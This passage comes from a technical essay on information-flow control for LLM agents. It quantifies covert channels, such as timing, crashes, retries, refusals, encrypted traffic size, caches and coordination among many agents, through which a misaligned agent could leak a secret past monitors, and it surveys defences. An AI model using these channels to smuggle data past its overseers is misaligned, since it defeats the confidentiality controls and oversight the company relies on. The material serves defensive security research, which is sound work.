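| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | about 2 minutes | about 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 21 minutes | about 2.5 million years |

If a run with eight requests and 20 steps takes ten minutes, the agent can leak about 0.1 bits per second. This is the rate at which the Orange Book recommended auditing, and it is well below the maximum the book considered acceptable, but the agent could still leak the whole key in half an hour. A thousand such agents working in parallel could leak 100 bits per second.

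Rate limits are therefore a reasonable way to protect model weights, as long as the company applies them to all its agents together. For a key, the company needs a limit on the total number of bits leaked. It can replace a key, though not the board's decision, so it could allow 13 choices, each among eight requests, then replace the key and start counting again. Those choices leak at most 39 bits and leave the key with at least 89 bits of strength.

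## What can be bounded when the signal is timing, failure or silence?

The 60.2-bit limit in the previous section covers which requests an agent sends and in what order, but not the pauses between them. The typing rules for ordinary programs leave out even more, because Volpano and colleagues proved their theorem only for pairs of runs that both finish. It doesn't cover what an observer learns when a program hangs or crashes. Researchers call this weaker guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference.

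### A program that leaks by stopping

The usual defence of this gap was that a run either finishes or doesn't, so it can leak at most one bit. That is true if the observer sees only the final result. Askarov and colleagues showed in 2008 that it is false for programs that produce output along the way. This is their example in the notation used here, where `skip` does nothing:

    i := 0;
    while i ≤ max do (
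        output i;
        if i = secret then (while true do skip);
        i := i + 1
    )

If the secret is 5, the program outputs the numbers from 0 to 5 and then gets stuck in the inner loop, so the last number it outputs is the secret.

The typing rules accept this program. The outer loop's condition contains only public variables, so the output happens under a low *pc*. The `if` raises *pc* to high, but nothing inside it assigns to a variable or produces output. The checker would reject a program that counted from 0 up to `secret` and then looped forever, even though it would behave identically, because the output would be inside a loop with a secret condition. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, which are built on such rules, all accept the first version. Proving that every loop ends would not solve the problem, because a crash can replace the infinite loop.

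The definition also had to be changed because it compares only runs that finish, so it would count a program as secure even if the program output its secret and then looped forever. Askarov and colleagues proposed a definition that covers output, and proved that the standard typing rules enforce it. For a deterministic program with given public inputs, the new definition requires every run to follow the same sequence of outputs. The secret can affect only how far along the sequence the run gets.

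An observer who waits for at most *t* outputs can therefore distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases, and by the counting bound the leak is at most log2(*t* + 1) bits. Askarov and colleagues proved two limits along these lines:

- To be sure of learning an N-bit secret, whatever its value, the observer must be prepared to wait for at least 2^N − 1 outputs. No program that satisfies the definition can do better than brute force.
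- If all values of the secret are equally likely, the chance of guessing it after *t* outputs is at most (*t* + 1) / 2^N. The gain over a blind guess is negligible for large secrets, as long as *t* grows only polynomially with N.

For example, a billion outputs would raise the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key to only about 1 in 3 × 10^29.

Short secrets get much less protection. In an experiment with FlowCaml on a 3 GHz machine, a program using the counting method leaked a 32-bit integer in under 6 seconds. At that rate, leaking a credit card number of about 50 bits would take roughly 18.5 days. Leaking the board's decision, which has four possible values, takes only three outputs. The second limit also depends on the values being equally likely. If most people choose from 10,000 common passwords, a program can count through that list, however long the passwords are.

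Some type systems prevent these leaks by banning every loop whose condition depends on a secret. Moore, Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security*, object that this rules out many useful and secure programs, such as this one:

    output 0;
    while secret > 0 do secret := secret − stride;
    output 1

If the public variable `stride` is positive, the loop always ends and the second output reveals nothing. Otherwise the loop ends only if the secret started at zero or less. Moore and colleagues run an automatic prover on the loop during execution, when the value of `stride` is known. The program continues only if the prover can show that public information alone determines whether the loop ends. Stopping the program reveals nothing about the secret, because the prover's result depends only on public information.

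They also describe a version with a leakage budget. It lets a program continue past loops when the prover can't determine whether they end, counts each one against the budget, and stops the program when the budget runs out. To see how often such loops occur in practice, they modified the Jif compiler to flag risky loops and ran it on a large existing program. They inspected the flagged loops and found that all of them were certain to end. The stronger guarantee may therefore add little burden for carefully written code.

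### Failures in an agent's run

An agent can stop for many more reasons than a loop can. It may crash, refuse the task, reach a spending limit or break a policy. In the previous section, contacting all four websites in a fixed order leaked 0 bits, but this assumed that the briefing agent always finished. If it can stop partway, an outsider may see from zero to four look-ups. Those five cases can carry up to 2.3 bits, enough to reveal the board's decision. The software can prevent this by sending all four requests itself, whether or not the agent is still running.

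Retries also add to the count. If the software makes up to three retries after a failed look-up, and the agent can influence whether each attempt fails, each site may receive one to four requests. That is 2 bits per site, or 8 bits across the four sites, even though the order never changes.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements to an agent defence that separates control from data, estimates that an exception triggered by a secret leaks one bit per execution. This is right if an outsider sees only whether the run failed. If the agent can fail at any point in a run of 20 visible requests, the outsider can distinguish 21 cases, and the run can leak up to 4.4 bits. The proposed remedy still makes sense. Tools would return failures as ordinary results marked "error", and the software would follow the same steps, with the same timing, after a success or a failure.

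Security checks can also cause visible failures, as the no-sensitive-upgrade check did. *APPA* (2026) criticizes systems that can only abort, because agents get stuck as labels keep rising, and it offers policy-approved ways to recover. Recovery would probably make sudden halts rarer. But if outsiders can see which recovery step the agent chooses, that choice can carry information, just as the choice of website did.

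A refusal also gives the agent information. If a monitor blocks an email because of a file's label, the agent learns something about the label, and its next action may pass this on. *Causality Laundering* treats this as a storage channel, with the refusal held in the agent's history. The paper's monitor, ARM, records a link from each refused call to the actions that follow, then checks whether any of these links leads to an outside channel. ARM is conservative by design, so it may flag actions that the refusal did not influence.

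### Why timing rules reject so many programs

In the earlier example, an agent chose among eight requests at each of 20 steps, which gave 60 bits. If someone watching the network can also tell four delays apart, each step has 8 × 4 = 32 possibilities, which gives 5 bits per step and 100 bits in total.

A type system can try to rule out such delays. Kashyap and colleagues discuss programs like this one:

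    if secret then (skip; skip) else skip;
    public := 0

The final value of `public` is always 0, but the assignment happens one step later when the secret is true. Adding another `skip` to the shorter branch fixes this. Padding doesn't always work for loops, because the number of repetitions may have no fixed limit. Type systems that account for timing therefore tend to ban either loops that depend on secrets or public actions after such loops. Some also ban branches that depend on secrets.

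Once an agent has read the memo, a ban on later public actions would block all its web look-ups, just as keeping *pc* high would. Padding response times is possible but slow. A model takes longer when it writes more, so the software would have to hold each response until the longest permitted response could have finished. If a step usually takes five seconds but may take two minutes, a 20-step run would take 40 minutes instead of under two.

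### What concurrency adds

The counting program is slow because a single thread can stop only once. *Securing concurrent programs with dynamic information-flow control* (Buiras, 2014) describes how parallel threads remove this limit. Each thread can leak one bit of the secret, so a 32-bit integer takes 32 threads instead of up to four billion outputs. A company that runs many agents at once faces a similar problem, because each agent can leak a separate bit by finishing or not finishing.

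Threads can also leak through the order of their outputs. Suppose two threads write to the same public log. The first waits five seconds if a secret is true and doesn't wait otherwise, while the second always waits one second. The order of the messages reveals the secret, so the observer doesn't need a clock.

Buiras and co-authors dealt with both problems in LIO, an information-flow library for the Haskell programming language. Work on secrets runs in a separate thread, and public work continues without waiting for it. To read the result, or even check whether the work has finished, a thread must first raise its own label to secret, after which it can no longer write to public channels.

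The same rule is useful for the FIDES version of the briefing agent, which made its four look-ups before it asked the isolated model to read the memo. If it had asked the isolated model first, the pause before the first look-up would have included the time that model spent on the memo. An outsider could have learned something about the memo from that pause, even though the agent choosing the websites never saw it.

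### Releasing outputs on a schedule

Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time at which a computer sends a single network packet could in principle encode an unlimited amount of information. They had already proposed predictive mitigation, a general way to limit such leaks, in 2010. The method does not depend on the program's internals, so it also suits a language model.

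A mitigator is software that holds a program's outputs and releases them on a schedule, such as one every ten seconds. As long as an output is ready for every slot, the timing reveals nothing. If no output is ready for a slot, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, usually by doubling the interval. An observer can learn nothing from the timing except when these switches happen.

Askarov, Zhang and Myers showed that with this doubling rule, the leak grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the running time. A short count shows why. Let *n* be the number of slots that would fit into the run at the original speed. Because each miss doubles the interval, there is room for at most log2(*n* + 1) misses, and each can fall in one of at most *n* slots. This gives

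    timing leakage ≤ (log2(n + 1))^2 bits

The exact number of patterns is smaller. Write F(*n*) for the number of patterns that the observer could see in *n* slots. If the first slot has an output, *n* − 1 slots remain. If it is empty, the remaining time holds only half as many slots, rounded down:

    F(0) = 1
    F(n) = F(n − 1) + F( floor((n − 1) / 2) )

The table compares a ten-second schedule with an agent that is free to send or withhold an output in every slot.

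| Length of run | Slots | Leakage without mitigation | Limit from the formula | Limit from the exact count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 60 bits | 35.2 bits | 13.4 bits |
| 1 hour | 360 | 360 bits | 72.2 bits | 26.9 bits |

If the earlier 20-step run takes ten minutes, the mitigator reduces its total from 100 bits to at most about 74. The choice of requests accounts for 60.2 of these and timing for the other 13.4. The limit includes silence, because an agent that stops leaves its remaining slots empty. It also holds whatever the model's motives are, provided every output goes through the mitigator.

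The main drawback is delay. After five missed slots, the ten-second interval grows to more than five minutes, even if the agent was late for an innocent reason. The mitigator can return to the fast schedule when a public event occurs, such as a new user request. It can also speed up for a program that keeps to the schedule. Both adjustments make the system more usable but allow more leakage.

Mitigation also makes stricter typing rules more practical. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) combines the two, so a program that passes the type check can leak only a bounded amount through external timing. Wu and Ford (2015) apply mitigation below the level of any programming language. Their prototype runs a whole operating system in a virtual machine with an artificial clock and paces its communication with the outside. An agent that writes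 and runs its own code would probably need something similar.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption normally hides the words exchanged between an agent's software and its model but not the size or timing of the messages, so outsiders may be able to observe part of what Costa and colleagues assumed they could not see. Many services send a response piece by piece as the model writes it, which gives an observer a long series of sizes and delays to study.

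In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals about the user's question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering questions from the encrypted replies alone, holding back some versions for testing.

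They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier gets 100% and random guessing about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The threshold given in the paper's text is 98%, but only 12 models in its results table are above that.) Size usually revealed more than timing. With Mistral Large, for example, the best score was 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, timing was slightly more useful.

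McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this projection is an extrapolation. The experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, so it could hardly detect a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

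According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the same work, those who could make these observations include a state with access to an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi router.

None of the three defences removed the problem. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
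| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

In the researchers' simulations, sending tokens in groups of five or more worked much better for most of the other models. The researchers also thought random text probably made the attack impractical with current methods. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, and the models they tested are now old. The results are therefore weak evidence of how exposed any particular service is today.

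The experiment's results are still relevant to agents because nobody in it was trying to send a message. A misaligned model can choose how much it writes, so its replies could carry information more reliably than the accidental patterns did. To limit this, a company can keep its agent's model traffic off public networks, or have the software send each reply in a fixed size and at a fixed time.

### Batching, padding and templates

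Several proposals for agents combine such measures. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) outline an operating system in which agents submit structured requests instead of using files and networks directly. They assume that an attacker may fully control the agent and accept that some covert channels will remain. Their list of channels and remedies is useful for checking a design, and counting shows what each remedy leaves open.

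| Channel | Proposed remedy | What an observer can still see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between requests | Release requests together in fixed windows | Which windows contain a request |
| Length of the output | Pad it to fixed-size blocks | The number of blocks |
| Whether the agent makes a call | Limit the rate of calls | Whether each permitted call happens |
| Choice among acceptable texts | Require templates and fixed lists of values | Which permitted values the agent chose |

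Padding can greatly reduce how much information an output's size carries. An output of any length up to 16,384 bytes can carry 14 bits through its size alone. Padding to blocks of 1,024 bytes leaves only 16 possible sizes, which lowers the limit to 4 bits. The software would have to send 16 blocks every time to lower it to zero. Templates also limit what an output can contain, but a form with three fields and four permitted values in each still carries 6 bits.

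The list is weakest on calls that the agent may or may not make. With one-minute windows, an agent that can leave any window empty can leak up to 60 bits an hour through that choice alone. A rate limit gives the agent fewer such choices, but each remaining one can still carry a signal. The software could instead send a dummy request in every empty window, which would hide the agent's choice if an outsider couldn't tell dummy requests from real ones.

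Zhao and colleagues say these measures would reduce the remaining channels to a level that is hard to exploit in practice. But they present AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no implementation or measurements.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), by contrast, argues that any claim about a covert channel must include its capacity. The paper places a monitor on an agent's outgoing text and media, then measures how much information a set of adversarial encoders can still get through. These measurements are better evidence than a list of remedies, but another encoder might get more through, so a defender who needs an upper limit still has to count the possible outputs.

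### Hardware below the program

A schedule controls when outputs leave the system, but programs that share a machine can also observe each other directly. Typing rules written for source code usually miss this. Kashyap and colleagues give an example similar to this one:

    if secret then a := b else a := c;
    public := 0

Both branches take the same number of steps, so a type system that counts steps accepts the program. But on a real processor, `b` may already be in the cache, a small fast memory, while `c` has to come from slower main memory. The time of the assignment to `public` then depends on the secret.

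Buiras and co-authors found this kind of problem in their own library, LIO, whose security proof did not model the processor's cache. One thread could change the cache's contents depending on a secret. This changed how far another thread got before its turn ended, so the order of public outputs also depended on the secret. The researchers fixed this by ending each turn after a set number of instructions instead of a set time, and showed that the new scheduler was secure against such attacks for programs using a single processor. They later found a similar leak in the way Haskell stores a computed value for reuse.

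A type system can account for hardware only by making assumptions about it. Zhang, Askarov and Myers state theirs explicitly, so that a chip designer can try to satisfy them. Cock, Ge and colleagues faced the same limit with seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel. They say that a well-designed kernel can provably eliminate storage channels, but that timing channels were still beyond formal analysis, so they measured two timing channels, collecting 2,000 hours of observations. Operating systems can close many such channels without slowing programs much, but only if the hardware has a way to clear all the state that programs share.

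The computers that run language models also have shared state. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work on services that save the processed beginning of one prompt and reuse it for others. A prompt with the same beginning gets a faster reply, so a customer can send test prompts and time the replies to infer what someone else on the same server has asked. This could expose the briefing agent's memo even if the agent makes no tool calls. The company can prevent it by turning off sharing between customers or by running the model on machines that no outsider can use.

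## What if the task requires some of the secret to come out?

Suppose a supplier emails a company director to ask for half an hour on Thursday, and the director's agent reads their private calendar before replying. Any useful reply reveals something about the calendar. But noninterference requires the reply to stay the same whatever the calendar contains, so the agent couldn't choose a time based on when the director is free.

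Ordinary software has the same problem. Myers and Sabelfeld point out in *Enforcing Robust Declassification* that many systems deliberately release sensitive information as part of working correctly, and therefore violate noninterference. The Mobius research consortium gives the example of a program that publishes an average salary, which could expose individual salaries. If ten employees earn 50,000 on average and the figure rises to 51,000 when an eleventh joins, anyone can work out that the newcomer earns 61,000.

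Noninterference is even harder to achieve with language models. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) consider it too strong a target for agents, because any word a model reads may slightly affect any word it writes later.

### Four questions about a release

Declassification is a deliberate, permitted release of information derived from a secret. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands group the many definitions of the term by which of four questions they address. The table applies these questions to the supplier's request.

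| Question | A possible rule for the calendar |
| --- | --- |
| What may come out? | One free half-hour on Thursday, and nothing about other meetings |
| Who may release it? | The director |
| Where in the system may the release happen? | Only in the step that sends replies |
| When may it happen? | Only after the supplier has asked |

A company that answers only some of these questions may leave a large gap. If its rule covers who, where and when but not what, the reply could contain the whole calendar.

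*Multi-run security*, by Birgisson and Sabelfeld, shows how to state the "what" exactly. A policy divides the possible secrets into classes. The observer may learn which class the secret belongs to, but must not be able to rule out any other member of that class. If the policy lets a program release the remainder when a secret number is divided by 4, the line `public := secret mod 4` is acceptable, but `public := secret mod 6` is not. When the secret is 0, the second line outputs 0, which rules out 4 even though the policy puts 0 and 4 in the same class.

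A program can also misuse a permitted release by changing what it applies to. Suppose the policy permits the release of variable `a` but not `b`:

    a := b;
    public := a

The second line looks like the permitted release, but it reveals `b`. Birgisson and Sabelfeld's checker rejects the program because it changes `a` before releasing it. An agent that is allowed to send out the contents of a field called "free time" could leak other data the same way if it can also write to that field.

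Repeated questions are another problem. An eight-hour day has 16 half-hour slots, so a supplier allowed to ask whether a given slot is free can learn the whole day's availability with 16 questions. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore apply the policy to everything an attacker could learn by running the program with every possible public input, rather than to each run separately.

### Keeping outsiders out of the decision

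The supplier's email might also ask the agent to attach the full calendar. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, addresses this danger by allowing releases only if an attacker cannot influence what the system releases or whether it releases anything.

The formal version compares what an observer sees under different attacks. Write obs(*s*, *A*) for the observation when the secret is *s* and the attacker does *A*. For every pair of secrets and every pair of attacks,

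    if obs(s1, A) = obs(s2, A) then obs(s1, B) = obs(s2, B)

If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one attack, they must not be able to with any other, so an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Under a strict reading, this rule even stops the supplier from choosing the day, since a question about Friday would release different information from a question about another day. In practice, someone trusted has to approve the harmless part of the request, such as the day, before the agent acts on it.

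*SPIDES* (2026), which describes information-flow control for agents that use a web browser, turns robust declassification into a rule for tools that only send data. The software allows a call if either of two conditions holds:

- Neither the agent's context nor the call contains untrusted information.
- Everyone who would receive the information has permission to read it.

The first condition lets an agent send private data anywhere, so it has the same weakness against a misaligned agent as the FIDES rule on consequential actions.

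The definition still works if the defender treats the model as the attacker. It then requires that the model have no influence over what information comes out or whether any comes out. This is the right requirement for a misaligned agent, but it is hard to meet when the model also writes the reply, so the company has to take as much of the decision as it can away from the model.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the secret

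The task determines how much of the decision the company can take away from the agent. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would complete it whatever the data are. The calls may refer to stored results by name. Their simplest example is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The same two calls work for any mailbox. If the user wants a summary instead, the plan needs a third call, to an isolated model that writes it, but the sequence still doesn't depend on what the emails contain.

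A task is data-dependent if different data require different calls or responses, as in the earlier example of adding a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand.

| Environment | Data-independent | Data-independent with an isolated model | Data-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
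| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About four-fifths of the tasks are data-independent. For these, the software can make the agent commit to a plan before it opens anything secret, as Girrens and Wang do for every plan. The plan for the supplier's email could be:

1. Store Thursday's calendar entries as `#calendar`.
2. Have an isolated model write a reply from `#calendar`, and store it as `#reply`.
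3. Send `#reply` to the supplier.

The agent makes the same calls in the same order whatever the calendar contains, so its choice of actions reveals nothing about the calendar. The text of the reply still can, because the isolated model has read the calendar and can word a polite answer in many ways. If it can choose among 16 equally acceptable replies, its choice can carry 4 bits, twice as many as are needed to encode the board's decision on the takeover offer. If a calendar entry reveals that decision, the reply could leak it.

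A fixed format, such as "The director is free at" followed by a time, stops the model from choosing the wording but still lets it choose the time. If four slots are free, its choice of which one to offer carries 2 bits, enough to encode the board's decision, even though the reply is true. The company can prevent this by having ordinary code pick the first free slot, so that the reply reveals only what the company decided to release.

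Fixing the plan first also doesn't stop the planner from choosing to leak a secret. A planner that hasn't read the memo can still guess from the file name that the memo is valuable, and write a plan that sends `#memo` to the supplier. Someone other than the planner therefore has to decide whether the supplier may receive each item.

In a data-dependent task, the action itself may have to reveal something. Suppose the director tells the agent to accept the supplier's invitation if Thursday at three is free, and to decline it otherwise. The plan can state this in advance:

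    calendar := read_calendar()
    if free(calendar, "Thursday 15:00") then accept() else decline()

A checker like Girrens and Wang's would reject this plan because a secret condition determines which message the supplier gets. The company can declassify the condition, which releases one bit whose meaning everyone knows beforehand. Ordinary code should work out whether the slot is free, because a misaligned model could answer yes or no according to some other secret in the calendar.

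Some tasks, such as "deal with whatever looks urgent", depend on a condition that nobody can write down in advance. The company then has to let a model choose what to do after reading the data, and limit the options it can choose from.

### Who decides what comes out?

The main candidates for approving a release are a person, a fixed rule and a second model, and *APPA* allows all three. When a tool call breaks the policy, the software can ask one of these authorities for permission. Each ruling covers one exact call and expires once the call goes through. It doesn't lower the label on the data, so the agent needs a new ruling to send the same secret again. The company sets limits in advance on what each authority may approve, and the agent's model can't forge a ruling or extend those limits.

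Recovery steps of this kind helped agents finish much more work. In a set of simulated office tasks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with APPA, but 35% without the suggested ways to recover from a refusal. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across two benchmarks, although these runs reused 44 task designs. The attacks came from outsiders, and the threat model excludes covert channels from a malicious model.

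#### A person

The director knows things that no rule records, such as whether this supplier should hear about a trip abroad. But people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. The director also sees only the message, and so can't tell why the agent offered three o'clock rather than ten.

Approval is therefore more useful before the agent reads the secret, because the director can then approve a rule, such as "offer the first free slot", instead of judging what might be hidden in each finished message.

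#### A fixed rule

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the model only proposes values, such as a time interval or a file path. Trusted code puts each value into a standard form, checks it against trusted data and permits its use in one particular field. Free-text explanations don't qualify for release.

*MNC* (2026) applies a similar idea to messages between agents. The application lists the possible messages in advance, along with a test of whether each contains enough information for the task and an estimate of how much it discloses. If no message is acceptable, the software can hand the private computation to another component, send nothing or ask the user. *MNC* also notes that checking a message's text may not control whether someone later forwards or stores it.

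A fixed list of permitted values limits what a misaligned model can leak, because the defender can count the options. But *APPA* warns that a malicious model can pick a false value from the list, and that even a short list is a channel. The company therefore has to decide separately whether a value that passes the format check should be treated as public.

#### A second model

A second model can judge messages that no rule anticipated, but it makes mistakes. The best evidence on how often comes from FlowSeal, which uses a second model to check outgoing messages. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against an attack that presented disclosure as ordinary teamwork on a shared document. With the second model working, 0.5% of the sensitive items leaked, compared with 24.9% when the researchers made it approve everything.

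FlowSeal also withheld information that it should have released. In another test, where the data's owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, agents protected by FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under other defenses. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate mostly to agents asking for consent less often, so it doesn't measure only the second model's errors. They name paraphrase as that model's main weakness. The model can miss a reworded secret, and it can block a harmless message that only mentions a private record.

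Štorek and colleagues try to help the second model by showing it only the one to three passages of the conversation that most influenced the agent. Their method, GIF, finds them by slightly changing each passage's numerical representation and measuring how much the probabilities of the agent's next word shift. The second model then answers "allow" or "deny". On their detection measures, it scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as when it was given the whole transcript.

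That comparison doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. Another test checked whether the influence scores alone could separate runs that broke the rules from runs that didn't. It measured the chance that a random violation would rank above a random harmless run, where guessing gives 50%. In the best setting, the average was 91% and 92% on two prompt-injection benchmarks, but only 75% on the benchmark for private information. Leaks may therefore be harder to detect than hijacking, even though the agents in these tests weren't trying to hide them.

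GIF's guarantee covers only small changes to the text the model read. Changing "accept" to "reject" in a memo is a large change, so the model could behave very differently afterward without violating the guarantee. GIF can also use a much smaller model to estimate influence. This made almost no difference to the results in tests, but an honest small model might not share a misaligned model's private reasons for choosing one website over another.

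Repeated attempts make a checker's errors more serious. When FlowSeal blocks a message, the agent can rewrite it and try again. If a checker missed 2% of leaking messages and its errors were independent, an agent that made 35 attempts would get at least one leaking message through about half the time. A misaligned agent could also learn from each refusal, so the company should limit retries.

Some designs allow the second model to refuse a release but not to grant one. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a model can veto an action or send it to someone else for review, while the permission covers one sender, one recipient and one exact message. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a model to find evidence but does not let the model's explanations authorize a release. A mistake by the model can cause a needless refusal, but it can't override the fixed rules. This seems the safest role for a second model, especially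 if it might be misaligned too.

### Treating a stop as a release

Programs also release information by finishing or getting stuck. The previous section described two ways to handle this: ignore such leaks, or forbid public actions after any loop that depends on a secret. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, offer a middle course for systems that mix trusted and untrusted code. They start from the strict rule and treat each exception as a declassification. In their language, a programmer marks a block whose ending may become public:

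    tini to L with auth do
        while secret > 0 do skip;
    public := 0

Here the loop is inside the marked block, and the assignment to `public` comes after the block. When the block ends, the monitor lowers *pc*, the label that records how secret the path so far is. Without the mark, the monitor would stop the program before the assignment, because reaching it reveals that the loop ended.

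The program needs permission to reveal part of a secret. The value `auth` names the most secret level whose information may be revealed when a block ends. It also records whether the program may use it to release data or only the fact that a block ended. Trusted code can give untrusted code a weaker version, which untrusted code can't strengthen. Someone who sees the block end may then rule out only those secrets that a person with access to the named level could already rule out.

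Bay and Askarov illustrate this with an untrusted news widget that displays a user's favorite topic. On every tenth use, it fetches news from a server that may never answer. The user's code allows whether the widget finishes to reveal information at the news level, but not the favorite topic, so the widget may wait for the server. If it ran a loop that depended on the favorite topic, the monitor would not lower *pc*, and no public action could follow. One of their test programs, about 500 lines long, needed this kind of permission nine times.

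The monitor lowers *pc* only after the whole block ends. If a program could lower *pc* anywhere, it could do so inside each branch of a secret condition and then write a different public value in each.

A company could give each part of an agent's run limited permission of this kind. For example, it could let the part that looks up trains reveal that a website failed to respond, but not let the part that reads the memo reveal whether it finished or failed. The public look-ups would then have to go ahead in either case. The permissions have to be narrow, because Bay and Askarov's method doesn't stop a program from misusing its permission.

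They leave open how to make these releases robust, so that an attacker can't influence what a program reveals by stopping. Birgisson and Sabelfeld had shown in 2011 why this matters. In their example, the attacker supplies a number that selects one binary digit of the secret, and the program hangs if that digit is 1, so each run reveals one digit. The Jif compiler had approved a program that leaked one binary digit per second this way, enough to reveal a credit card number within a minute, compared with weeks for the counting program in the previous section.

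One remedy is to prevent any value that depends on both the secret and the attacker's input from deciding whether the program ends. All the runs together can then reveal at most one bit beyond what the program is permitted to release. A misaligned agent can act as the attacker by choosing which digit of the secret to signal in each run, so a company that restarts failed runs should treat the model's choices as attacker input when it applies this rule.

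## Can agents coordinate when each one passes its own check?

The guarantees so far mostly concern one agent at a time, but a company may run thousands. Agents can coordinate by communicating, so that what one agent has read affects what another sees. A defender can label and bound this information flow. Agents can also act together without communicating, because they had the same training or saw the same public event. Information-flow control can't block this kind of coordination because no secret moves between the agents.

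### Secure parts, insecure whole

A group of agents can still leak secrets when each agent passes its own check. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) proposed a security property that still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) retells McCullough's example of a property that can fail when systems are connected.

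In a simplified version, a machine receives secret jobs and sends out one finished job for each. Anyone may send it a public "cancel" command. If no job is in progress when the command arrives, the machine publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time, at random. If a job is in progress, it publishes nothing. If the machine is fast enough to finish every job before a command arrives, an outsider sees the notice half the time whatever the secret jobs are, and so learns nothing about them.

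Two such machines can form a loop in which each sends its finished jobs to the other and a cancel command reaches both at once. A job that enters the loop never leaves it, so one of the machines is always working on it.

| What the outsider sees | No secret job | A secret job in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 25% | 50% |
| A notice from the first machine only | 25% | 25% |
| A notice from the second machine only | 25% | 25% |
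| Both notices | 25% | 0% |

An outsider who sees both notices knows that nobody submitted a job. McLean puts the channel's Shannon capacity at about 0.17 bits per use, though a direct calculation from these figures gives 0.16. The largest entries in each row of this table add up to 1.25, so the min-entropy formula gives log2 1.25, or 0.32 bits. Each machine alone leaked nothing only because jobs never arrived too fast for it, and the other machine breaks that assumption.

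McLean attributes the failure to feedback. The property in the example, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs, some third run combines the secret inputs of one with the public behavior of the other. In a chain, the second machine only has to accept what the first one sends, but in a loop the first must also accept what comes back, so the third run may not exist.

McLean compares several properties of this kind. The table shows what happens when both parts have the same property.

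| Property | What it requires | Survives a chain? | Survives a loop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | Any secret history can occur with any public history | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can occur with any public history | Yes | Not always |

McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes restrictiveness, which is also preserved when systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving it.

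The properties that survive have drawbacks for agents. Separability forbids public events from affecting secret outputs, so it rules out an agent that puts public train times into a confidential briefing. All three properties in the table also don't account for probabilities, so an agent would satisfy them if the board's decision changed only how often the agent visited the train site.

Under a more practical rule from Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002), only components that both handle secrets and have publicly visible events need verification. A component that handles secrets but has no publicly visible events satisfies most of these properties automatically, even if it is a Trojan horse, though some of the properties also require that it never refuse an input, since a refusal is a signal. A component that never touches a secret also satisfies most of them automatically.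 A company could therefore let many unverified agents work on the memo, as long as none of them can act in public, and concentrate its checks on the few agents that handle secrets and can act in public.

The company can avoid the composition problem by counting the traces of everything the agents do together. The log2 N limit then holds however the agents are connected.

### Shared files need labels too

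Suppose Agent A has read a memo about the board's decision and may write notes to an internal folder. Agent B has not read the memo, but it reads the folder and contacts public websites. A's write passes its check because no outsider can open the folder. B's web request passes because B has never seen the memo. If B chooses which website to contact based on A's note, that choice still leaks the board's decision.

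The software can prevent this by giving the note A's label and adding that label to B's conversation when B reads it. But if A creates a note only when the board accepts the offer, B can infer from an empty folder that the board didn't accept, and there is no note to carry a label. This is the same problem as the skipped assignment that defeated the run-time monitor. The company therefore has to label the folder itself before the agents start, so that checking it counts as reading a secret even when it is empty.

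A shared cache can also leak information between agents. If agent A has already fetched a page, agent B may get it faster and infer that A fetched it. The simplest fix is a separate cache for each label. Agents working with secrets may read the public cache but not write to it, and agents working with public data may not access the secret cache.

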